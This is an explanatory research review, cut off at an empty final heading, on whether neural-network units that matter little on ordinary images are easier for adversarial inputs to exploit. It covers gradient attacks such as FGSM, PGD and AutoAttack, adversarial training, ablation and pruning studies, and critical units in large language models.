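# Whether low-importance units in neural networks are more vulnerable to adversarial inputs

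## What does it mean for a unit to be important, or to be vulnerable?

A neural network that classifies images contains thousands of small computing elements called units. Engineers can often delete a large share of them and lose little accuracy. The same networks fail on adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered very slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. The units that matter least on ordinary images may also be the ones that an attacker disturbs most easily, and this disturbance may help produce the error. Most of the experiments that bear directly on this question used small image classifiers and appeared between 2018 and 2024.

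### Inside a classifier

The network's first layer takes in pixel values, each later layer takes in the previous layer's output, and the last layer gives one score per class. A unit is one element of a layer. In the simplest design, it multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The usual function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the unit's activation for the input image. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step to lower the loss, which measures how badly the scores match the correct labels.

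Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters, often three pixels by three, across its input. Each filter produces a grid of values, called a feature map or channel, that shows where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. Researchers usually treat the entire map as one unit.

The last layer gives each class a score, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes. If a picture of a cat gets 7.2 for "cat", 4.2 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 3.0. An attack succeeds once it pushes the margin below zero.

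### Attacks and defences

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the standard definition. An adversarial example for a correctly classified image is any valid image that lies within a distance ε of it, the perturbation limit, and that the network puts in a different class. A common choice of ε for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, is 8/255 per pixel value, which lets each value move by at most eight of the 256 brightness levels in a stored image.

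Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that such small changes matter because a unit adds them up. If a unit has n inputs with weights of average size m, and every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the weighted sum grows by ε × m × n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. With ε = 8/255, the weighted sum of a unit connected to all of them can therefore change by about 96 times the average weight size, even though each value changes by only about 3% of its range.

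Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies this idea to a whole network in one step. It uses the gradient of the loss to find whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, then moves every value by ε in that direction. With a large ε of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step, usually starting from a random point within the limit. Each time, it computes the gradient, moves each value slightly in the direction that raises the loss and clips the result back inside the limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on single images. The final losses clustered tightly, and the researchers conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not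 do significantly better.

That did not hold for every network. Croce and Hein showed that PGD can fail badly when the logits are very large, because the gradient of the usual loss then rounds to zero. Dividing all the logits by a constant lets the attack work again without changing any of the network's answers, so the network only appeared robust. Their remedy, AutoAttack, has no settings to tune and combines two improved versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds, one of which needs no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 published models. In nearly every case it gave a lower robust accuracy (the share of adversarial images that the network gets right) than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They present it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

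*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete and with knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues designed such attacks by hand and got past all thirteen published defences they tested, even though almost all of the original papers had already included adaptive attacks of their own. Any test of whether deleting certain units protects a network must therefore let the attacker target the network that remains after the deletion.

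Adversarial training has held up better than any other defence. The training algorithm uses an attack such as PGD to replace each image with an adversarial version, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that version. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem, where the goal is to find the weights that minimise the highest loss any allowed perturbation can cause, averaged over the training images. Their 2017 CIFAR-10 network reached 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks.

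The figure is much higher now. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests with AutoAttack, is 75.28% accurate under attack at 8/255 and 93.6% accurate on ordinary images (its clean accuracy). But adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, by an average of 7.6 percentage points across the 96 CIFAR-10 models Bunzel compared with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. Some of the remaining failures may not reflect a flaw in the network. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work that put the ceiling for accuracy under attack near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people too.

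### Measures of importance

The most direct measure of a unit's importance is its ablation effect, which is how much the accuracy, loss or output on ordinary test images changes when one switches the unit off in the trained network. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, compare this to how neuroscientists study a brain through the effects of damage.

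Even a measure as direct as ablation involves choices, such as what value to give the ablated unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, held each ablated activation at zero, and in convolutional networks they did this to the whole feature map. They also tried holding it at its average value, but this reduced the network's performance more.

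A unit's measured importance also depends on the test images. According to *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), single units can matter for accuracy on particular classes while having little effect on overall accuracy. The overall effect is almost bound to be small when there are many classes. In a test with 1,000 equally common classes, removing a unit that reduced accuracy on one class to zero without affecting the others would lower overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

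Full ablation is also slow. VGG-16, a network used in many of these experiments, has 4,224 convolutional feature maps (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016, *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*), and each one needs its own run through the data. Engineers who prune networks, permanently removing weights or units to make them smaller, therefore use faster ways to estimate importance.

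- **Weight size.** Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, add up the absolute values of a filter's weights and remove the filters with the smallest sums. This needs no images at all. The reasoning is that small weights tend to produce weak activations.
- **Activity.** Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Network Trimming*, count how often a unit outputs zero. On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 631 units of VGG-16 were at zero more than 90% of the time.
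- **Weight into the logits.** In the layer just before the logits, a unit's contribution to a class is its activation times its weight into that class's logit. A unit that feeds equally into every logit raises them all together and leaves the margin alone, so what counts for the answer is the difference between its weight into the true class and its weight into the rival.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, compute the contribution on adversarial images and for the attacker's target class. So a unit can be "important" in their sense even if it is inactive on every ordinary image.

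Multiplying a unit's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation approximates ablation more closely. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) developed a version of this method in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* because they doubted that weight size reflects importance.

A 2016 paper by Molchanov and colleagues had already given reason for this doubt. They ranked the units within each layer by several measures and compared each ranking with the one from ablation, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on ImageNet, weight size scored 0.57 and activity scored −0.06. In a network of the same design, trained further on photographs of 102 kinds of flower, weight size scored 0.17 and activity scored 0.54. Using activity to pick out the unimportant units would therefore have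 found roughly the right ones for the flowers but an arbitrary set for ImageNet. The rest of this report mainly measures importance by the effect of ablating a unit, tested on ordinary inputs. Results that use a stand-in for this measure are less certain, because the stand-in may rank units differently.

### Three claims inside "more vulnerable"

"Unimportant units are more vulnerable" can mean that their activations shift more under attack, that their shifts do more to cause the wrong answer, or that removing them makes the network more robust. Papers move freely between these meanings, and readers can easily take evidence for one as evidence for another.

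This example uses invented numbers to show how a unit's importance and vulnerability can differ. Three units feed the logits, the margin on the ordinary image is 3.0, there is one rival class, and all other units do not change during the attack. A unit's "weight into the margin" is its weight into the true class minus its weight into the rival.

| Unit | Ordinary activation | Activation under attack | Weight into the margin | Change in margin from the shift | Ordinary margin if the unit is ablated |
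|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 2.1 | +0.05 | +0.1 | 3.0 |
| B | 4.0 | 3.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 | −5.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.4 | −1.5 | −1.8 | 3.3 |

The changes add up to −3.7, so the margin falls from 3.0 to −0.7 and the network gets the image wrong.

Unit A is unimportant and shifts the most, but its shift does no harm. Anyone who measured only shifts would wrongly identify it as the weak point. Unit B does the most damage even though it shifts the least, because the output depends heavily on it. Removing B does not help, since the network then fails on the ordinary image too. Suri and Evans (2020) report a similar result in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, where pruning the units on which the output depended most lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

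Unit C fits the suspicion. It is nearly inactive on the ordinary image, but the attack activates it, and its new activity pushes the output towards the rival. With C ablated, the network classifies this particular adversarial image correctly, with a margin of +1.4. But the attacker can make a new adversarial image for the network without C. The new attack needs only to push B from 4.0 to just under 2.3, and we can't tell from the old image whether that is possible within the perturbation limit.

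Removing units can also improve robustness for reasons unrelated to those units. Pruning often comes with retraining, which changes all the remaining weights and may itself cause the improvement.

Zhang and colleagues measure shift both as the average absolute difference between a unit's ordinary and adversarial values and as the ratio of that difference to the unit's ordinary size. In the example, A moves by twenty times its ordinary activation, C by six times and B by a quarter. The ratio can mislead here, because a unit that is barely active on ordinary images will show a huge ratio after even a modest shift. In an ordinarily trained VGG-16 under PGD at 8/255, Zhang and colleagues found a ratio of 1.54 in the twelfth convolutional layer before ReLU and 20.59 immediately after. ReLU sets many of the ordinary values to zero, and the smaller divisor probably explains much of the increase.

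### Two uses of "sensitivity"

Zhang and colleagues call a unit sensitive when its activation shifts a lot between an ordinary image and its adversarial version. Suri and Evans instead measure sensitivity by the smallest change to one unit's activation that flips the network's answer, with a smaller change meaning a more sensitive unit. In the layer before the logits, that change is exactly the margin divided by the size of the unit's weight into the margin. Among the invented units, B needs a change of 1.5, C needs 2.0 and A needs 60, so B is the most sensitive and A the least. Ranking the units by absolute shift reverses the order to A, C, B.

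Li and colleagues call a layer sensitive if pruning it lowers accuracy, and *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) lists "connection sensitivity", which measures how steeply the loss changes with a single weight. From here on, *shift* means how far an attack moves a unit's activation, and *influence* means how much the output changes per unit of change in that activation.

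## What happens when units are removed from a trained network?

Giving a network more units per layer rarely makes it worse at classifying new images, even when it already has far more weights than there are training images. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) trained the same designs at widths from a quarter to four times the standard size to find out where the extra capacity goes. Much of it went into units the networks could do without, which the paper calls frivolous. The team counted prunable units, whose removal barely changes the network's answers, and redundant units, whose activity is a weighted sum of the activity of other units in the same layer.

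### How much of a network is spare?

To measure prunability, Casper and colleagues switched off a growing share of randomly chosen units and recorded how many test images kept the label the intact network had given them. A network's score was the share of units they could switch off before 20% of the labels changed. They kept the best result from three random draws. A 20% tolerance is generous, but the trends looked similar at the other tolerances they tried.

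Finding the largest removable set exactly would take an impractical amount of computation. The score therefore measures how well a network tolerates losing random units, but doesn't identify which units are spare. The removals were also more scattered than in most ablation studies, because the researchers treated each position in a convolutional feature map as a separate unit, so a channel typically lost only some of its values.

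To measure redundancy, the researchers treated each channel as one unit and applied principal component analysis to each layer's activations across the test set. This finds the combined directions along which the activations vary most. They counted the directions needed to account for 95% of the variance and classed the rest of the layer as redundant. If 100 directions were enough for a layer of 256 channels, 156 channels would count as redundant, but the method does not identify which 156.

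The networks included ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, AlexNet and ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, and small fully connected networks on synthetic data. Doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable units and the number of redundant units, except for redundancy in Inception-v3 and prunability in ResNet-56 networks trained on random labels. In an untrained network with random weights, both numbers should exactly double, so the excess comes from training. The number of units that were not prunable, or not redundant, also rose, but more slowly, so widening a network did more than add prunable or redundant units.

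The training choice that mattered most was the spread of the random weights a network starts from. Among AlexNets that differed only in this respect, some grew more prunable units as they widened and others grew more redundant ones. Common methods for preventing overfitting had modest effects:

- data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images
- dropout, which switches off random units during training
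- weight decay, which keeps weights small

Casper and colleagues varied batch size, learning rate and the amount of training in some of their networks and saw no difference in the trends. The optimiser affected redundancy in the small synthetic networks, where plain gradient descent without momentum produced the most.

So the number of low-importance units depends on a network's width and initialization. A result about such units in one AlexNet may not hold for another with different starting weights, let alone for a different architecture.

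### Removing one unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time in three networks: a fully connected one with two hidden layers for MNIST, a convolutional one with 11 layers for CIFAR-10 and a residual one with 50 layers for ImageNet. They wanted to know whether the units that respond mainly to one class are the important ones. Their selectivity index is the difference between a unit's average activation on the class that activates it most and its average on all other classes, divided by the sum of those two averages. A unit that averages 3.0 on cats and 1.0 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

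A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance. In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the effect of its ablation on test loss was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated. Removing selective channels from the ImageNet network did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

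Morcos and colleagues also removed units cumulatively, in random order, and measured how fast training accuracy fell. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they can fit only by memorising, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks of the same design trained on true labels, the five that did best on new images also lost accuracy more slowly as units were removed than the five that did worst. Across another 192 models with varied training settings, tolerance to ablation had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. A network in which most single units seem dispensable therefore often performs well on new images, and its low-importance units aren't necessarily a result of poor training.

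These results concern a network's average performance, which can hide large losses on individual classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* reports the effects of removing units from AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing a unit that responds to beds from the last convolutional layer of the Places AlexNet lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on "bedroom" by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

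Such specialized units were common. In the three layers the researchers plotted, removing any single unit lowered the Places AlexNet's overall accuracy by no more than 1%, yet more than half of the units in its last convolutional layer each lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10% when removed. When the researchers picked and removed the most damaging units for a given class one after another, accuracy on that class fell by about 28% on average after five removals and by more than 40% after ten. Removing random units instead made a negligible difference.

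The worst-hit of 365 classes will show some loss by chance even if the removed unit does nothing, so the study included a control with the same bias. The researchers rotated a layer's activations at random, zeroed one coordinate and rotated the result back, which erases a random mixture of units. The worst-hit classes lost less than when a real unit was removed, so the specialisation is a property of the individual units. It was weaker in networks trained with dropout on whole channels, which spreads information about a class over many units, and in networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training.

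### Why a small ablation effect can mislead

A unit can also look unimportant because another unit computes the same thing. Casper and colleagues show algebraically that copies of a unit can be easy or hard to remove depending on the weights that follow them. In an invented example, units D and E are exact duplicates, each with activation 2.0 on an ordinary image. All other units together contribute −1.0 to the margin, so D and E must together contribute more than 1.0 for the network to classify the image correctly.

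| Wiring | D's weight into the margin | E's weight into the margin | Intact margin | Without D | Without E | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared work | +1 | +1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Idle copy | +2 | 0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Opposed weights | +6 | −4 | 3.0 | −9.0 | 11.0 | −1.0 |

With shared work, the network still classifies the image correctly after losing either unit, so a test that counts correct answers gives both an ablation effect of zero, even though the right answer depends on the pair. With an idle copy, the network can lose E but needs D, although their activations are identical on every image. With opposed weights, both units are redundant, but deleting D makes the answer wrong. To remove D in this case, an engineer would first have to add its weight to E's, giving E a weight of +2.

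The three networks give the same output on every image, so an attack affects them equally. Because D and E compute the same thing, a change to the image that alters one activation also alters the other. If an altered image lowers both activations from 2.0 to 0.4, the margin becomes −0.2 in every row. Ablating one unit leaves its backup working, while an attack on the input affects both. A unit can therefore contribute to an attack's effect even if ablating it has no effect.

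Real networks seem to contain such backups. Morcos and colleagues trained fully connected networks with dropout of 10%, 20% or 30%. Removing units did little harm until the share removed exceeded roughly the share that dropout had switched off in training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels deteriorated much faster than those trained on true labels. The researchers had predicted this because they expected a memorising network to make only enough copies to withstand dropout.

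One remedy is to measure a unit's effect in combination with others. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of methods for studying the inside of networks, describes one such technique, Neuron Shapley. A unit's Shapley value is the average effect of removing it, taken over every order in which the units could be removed. In the shared-work row, removing D first leaves the answer correct, but removing it after E makes the answer wrong, so D and E each get half the credit. This method takes much more computation, and most of the studies that compare importance with vulnerability use simpler scores.

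#### What averages hide

Pruning, like removing single units, can cause large losses that a steady overall accuracy conceals. In *Selective Brain Damage*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) removed individual weights rather than units, gradually during training so that the other weights could adapt. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning. With 90% of the weights removed, a ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet fell by 4.1 percentage points from 76.68%. Accuracy fell by 16.9 points on the class "muzzle" but rose by 4.7 on "CD player". For 582 of the 1,000 classes, accuracy changed by significantly more or less than the average change.

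With only 10% of the weights removed, they counted 51 such classes, but a test with a 5% threshold applied to 1,000 classes should flag about 50 by chance. The evidence for selective damage therefore comes from the heavier levels of pruning. It is weaker for CIFAR-10, where two of the ten classes showed a significant change with 90% of the weights removed.

Hooker and colleagues then looked for images on which the most common prediction among 30 pruned networks differed from the most common prediction among 30 intact ones. At 90% pruning, these made up 10.27% of the ImageNet test images and 2.16% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Intact networks also did badly on these images, many of which had wrong labels, showed several objects or required fine distinctions. Units and weights that seem unimportant on average may therefore matter for difficult images. These images plausibly have the smallest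 margins, so an attacker would need to change them the least to alter the network's prediction.

#### What to put in place of the missing activation

The third difficulty is choosing a value for the ablated unit. Zero is not necessarily neutral for a given component, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists several alternatives. Mean ablation uses the component's average over a reference set, resample ablation uses its value on a different input, and optimal ablation uses the constant that minimizes the model's loss.

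*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains why these methods can disagree. An activation is the sum of its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Suppose a unit outputs 5.0 on every image, so its output carries no information about the image. Mean ablation and resampling change nothing, because the replacement value is also 5.0. Zeroing subtracts 5.0 times the outgoing weight from every sum that the unit feeds, and later layers may depend on that amount.

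Language models contain extreme cases of such near-constants. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found up to four huge values among roughly 40,000 in a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B. The largest averaged about 2,557 and varied little between texts, while a typical value was about 0.2. Setting these few values to zero cut the model's average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their averages left it at 68.94%. They would therefore rank among the most important values in the model if measured by zeroing, but among the least important if measured by mean ablation.

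Even the effect of zeroing varies widely between models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the test on many more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025). Zeroing raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.26 to about 18,441 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 6.38 to 7.09 in Gemma-2-9B. Mean ablation left perplexity unchanged in both models. The researchers found no clear way to predict which models would collapse.

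Morcos and colleagues showed that in image classifiers, mean ablation can instead do more damage than zero ablation, probably because a unit followed by ReLU often outputs zero anyway. Fixing such a unit at its average makes it weakly active even on images that don't contain the pattern it responds to.

Whether a unit's activation is set to zero or to its average (mean ablation) affects conclusions more often in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the accuracy lost under each method for units that handle grammar. The two losses correlated at 0.988 or more in the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often well away from zero.

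Two studies from 2026 found that their main results held across different methods of removing units. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the neurons linked to one domain of tasks hurt performance in that domain more than in others, whether the neurons' values were set to zero, replaced with their means or replaced with values from altered inputs. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the same group of components in GPT-2 small ranked first under every method, though the size of some effects changed.

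These three checks are only partly reassuring because they cover components at the top of an importance ranking, while the units suspected of being more vulnerable to adversarial inputs are at the bottom. Their effects are small and similar, so a change of method could easily reorder them.

### When a few units matter greatly

Most of the evidence so far suggests that networks tolerate the loss of almost any unit, but work on language models has found sets of three or four units whose joint loss destroys the model. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for such sets in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to the numerical form of a short input text 100 times and ranked every unit by how much its activation changed on average. They then zeroed the top-ranked units, adding one at a time, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

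The number of units this took ranged from 3 to 45. In Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, zeroing three of more than 1.1 billion units raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.23 to about 22,400 and reduced accuracy on seven benchmarks to zero. The damage was milder in some models. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct needed 45 removals, which raised its perplexity from 7.40 to about 101. Most of the critical units were at the output of the feed-forward part of a layer, where the layer adds its results to the representation that later layers use. The critical units were also concentrated in the first and last layers.

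Qin and colleagues tested every combination of the four critical units in two of the smaller models. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, as a range where there were several combinations.

| Critical units zeroed | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
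| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Ablating one unit at a time would have missed all of them. In the 3B model, removing one of the four even lowered perplexity slightly. As in the shared-work row of the earlier example, but on a much larger scale, each unit looks dispensable as long as the others remain.

It is less clear what the critical units do. Qin and colleagues set them to zero, so part of the collapse could come from the loss of a large constant, as with the massive activations. They repeated the test at three levels of numerical precision with almost identical results, which rules out rounding errors but not the loss of a constant. However, ranking units by the size of their activations failed to find the critical sets in three models of about 70 billion parameters, even after 1,000 removals, which is evidence against the constant explanation. Replacing the critical units' activations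 with their averages would test it more directly.

The search method bears on adversarial vulnerability because it ranks units by their shift. The top of the ranking contained the units whose joint removal harmed the model most, which suggests that low-importance units are not always the easiest to disturb. But a large shift wasn't enough to make a unit critical. In two other parts of the feed-forward layers, zeroing the 1,000 units with the largest shifts raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to only 307, whereas zeroing the four critical units raised it to more than 1.5 million.

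The noise was also random, whereas an attacker chooses the direction that does the most harm. It was strong as well. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the size of the critical set fluctuated at lower noise levels and settled at seven only once the noise reached the strength used in the main experiments. A ranking that needs strong noise to become stable may be of little use for understanding the slight changes that define adversarial examples.

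### Are small weights harmless?

Engineers often judge a weight's importance by its size. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, using LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, a set of 60,000 photographs in 100 classes. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, which is one connection between units. They sorted all the weights in a network by absolute size and divided them into ten equal groups.

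The size of a weight matched its importance poorly. The researchers zeroed weights one at a time and ranked them by the effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-10, only just over 25% of the largest tenth of weights were also in the most important tenth, compared with the 10% expected by chance. They caution that the effect of removing one weight from a large network is close to noise, so this comparison is most reliable for the small LeNet.

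They also zeroed each group in turn and retrained the rest of the network for 20 passes through the data. The two ResNets stayed near chance on CIFAR-10, at about 10% accuracy, after losing the largest tenth of their weights. The networks recovered after losing any other tenth, including the smallest. When they divided the weights more finely, they found that the lasting damage came from removing a narrow band around the largest 0.1% of weights.

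The experiment that sounds closest to a test of adversarial vulnerability disturbed the weights in each group and measured the loss of accuracy. Disturbing the weights differs from disturbing the input. Each input x adds w × x to a unit's sum, where w is its weight. Changing the weight by Δ changes the sum by Δ × x, whatever the size of the weight. Changing the input by δ changes the sum by w × δ, so a small weight passes on little of the change. A network could therefore be sensitive to changes in its small weights while those weights make it less sensitive to changes in its inputs.

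The evidence that small weights are fragile is thin. Adding a fixed amount to the largest tenth of the weights in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy by 45.18 percentage points. Adding the same amount to the smallest tenth lowered it by 1.27 points, and to a random tenth by 6.33 points. Chen and colleagues report 16 such comparisons across two networks, two datasets and four ways of changing the weights. In three of them, changing the smallest tenth lowered accuracy more than changing a random tenth, and one of those differences was just 0.14 points.

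The two clear exceptions came from ResNet-50 on Mini-ImageNet. Increasing or decreasing its smallest weights by a fixed amount led to reported losses of 8.91 and 8.83 points, about twice the losses for random weights. Chen and colleagues don't estimate how much these numbers would vary between runs, and they present the low-weight effect as an observation, not an established finding. The heat maps also show the networks' accuracy on Mini-ImageNet as no more than about 40%, yet the tables list losses of over 60 percentage points for the largest weights. Those losses can't be percentage points as labelled, which is another reason to treat the two exceptions with caution.

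## Why might an unimportant unit be easier to exploit, and why might it not?

The example of duplicate units D and E showed that an attack can work through a unit that has no ablation effect. This can happen even if the unit has no backup, because ablation tests only one fixed activation, while an attack can move the activation to any value that a small change to the image can produce. How likely this is depends on why the unit is unimportant.

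### The margin as a sum

In the layer just before the logits, each logit is a weighted sum of activations, so the margin over a given rival class is one too:

m = Σ vᵢhᵢ

Here hᵢ is the activation of unit i, and vᵢ is its weight into the margin. The formula omits a constant that doesn't depend on the image. Zeroing unit i changes the margin by −vᵢhᵢ, and an attack that shifts hᵢ by Δhᵢ changes the margin by vᵢΔhᵢ. For a unit in an earlier layer, the unit's influence on the margin replaces vᵢ, and the formula is only approximate.

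A unit can thus have a small ablation effect because its weight vᵢ is small or because its ordinary activation hᵢ is small. A small weight also limits the harm an attack can do through the unit, but a small activation doesn't. Three new hypothetical units show the difference.

| Unit | Ordinary activation h | Weight into the margin v | Shift under attack | Change in margin if zeroed | Change in margin from the shift |
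|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | +1.0 | −0.3 | −2.00 | −0.30 |
| Q | 0 | −0.8 | +1.0 | 0 | −0.80 |
| R | 0.5 | −0.02 | +3.0 | +0.01 | −0.06 |

The attack lowers the margin from 1.99 to 0.83, and the network still classifies the image correctly. Ablating Q has no effect, yet Q accounts for more than two-thirds of the drop in margin. R shifts the most but accounts for about a twentieth of the drop.

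If we add 100 units that are idle on the ordinary image, each with a weight of −0.02 and a shift of +0.5, the ordinary margin is still 1.99. Under attack, each new unit lowers the margin by 0.01. Together they reduce it to −0.17, so the network gets the adversarial image wrong. Deleting all 100 units would correct the answer on this image without changing the margin on the ordinary one, though the attacker could then look for another adversarial image.

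*When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) draws a similar distinction for hardware faults, between "crashed" neurons, which output zero, and "Byzantine" neurons, which output arbitrary values. For a network with one hidden layer whose units output values between 0 and 1, the paper proves that the number of crashes the network can tolerate is limited to the additional output error allowed divided by the largest outgoing weight. If the output can drift by another 0.1 and no outgoing weight exceeds 0.01, any ten units can crash. But if the values units can send are unbounded, no network can tolerate even one Byzantine neuron. Attacks on images fall somewhere between these two cases, because a ReLU unit's output has no upper limit but the attacker can influence it only through small changes to the pixels.

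### Which units could behave like Q?

The obvious units to exploit are those that respond to the rival class. A unit that detects dogs is idle on a picture of a cat and has a large negative weight into the margin of "cat" over "dog". But ablating it would hurt accuracy on dogs, so it is unimportant only for the cat picture. The suspicion that low-importance units are weak points depends on rarer units that are idle on nearly all ordinary images and still have sizeable outgoing weights.

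Training can leave an unimportant unit's weights at their random starting values. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) explains that ReLU has zero derivative for negative inputs, so a unit whose weighted sum stays negative on every training image passes no gradient back to its incoming weights. Its outgoing weights get no gradient either, because their gradient is proportional to the unit's activation, which is zero. Training therefore never corrects any harm these weights might do on unusual inputs.

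*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that weights left unchanged by training can make a network vulnerable. In its setting, the training data have no component in certain directions of the input space, and training adjusts only the weights into a single hidden layer. In the unused directions, those weights keep their initial values and multiply zero on every ordinary input, so deleting them would change no ordinary output. If the unused directions far outnumber the hidden units, and enough of the units that favour the wrong answer are active, a small change along one unused direction flips the answer. The same direction works for every input in the data's subspace.

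Real images fit this description only roughly. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance, but the images still vary a little in the rest. The researchers also trained a three-layer network on MNIST images reduced to 32 directions. When the first layer started with smaller weights, PGD needed larger changes to fool the network if it could alter the images along the unused directions, but the smaller weights made almost no difference if it could not.

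This proof is about unimportant directions, though, not unimportant units. It relies on hidden units that are already active on the ordinary input, because Melamed and colleagues could not guarantee what the inactive ones would do. The exploited weights may belong to units the network needs.

Weight decay also shrinks weights that training doesn't otherwise change, multiplying them at every step by one minus the product of the learning rate and the decay strength. With a constant learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.0005, about 2% of such a weight remains after 78,000 steps. Idle units with large leftover weights should therefore be more common in networks trained without weight decay or for a short time.

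### Can many weak units add up?

The 100 extra units in the example do damage through their combined effect. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses an artificial task in which weak input features also do damage in combination. One strong feature matches the correct label, +1 or −1, 95% of the time. Each of the other features is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted slightly towards the label.

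Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and the lean is 0.03. The sign of one weak feature gives the right label about 51% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 does so more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 reverses the lean, and the average is then right less than 1% of the time. The same move is far too small to reverse the strong feature.

Deleting one weak feature would change almost nothing, but deleting all of them would leave a classifier that is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is unavoidable in this task, where a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. They found a similar pattern in linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training on only the pixels that correlate relatively well with the label produced a robust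 classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

The weak features here are unimportant individually but essential as a group, like the units that share work in the earlier example of D and E. So this result supports linking vulnerability to a small *single-unit* ablation effect, but not to units that the network could lose all at once.

### What steers an attack

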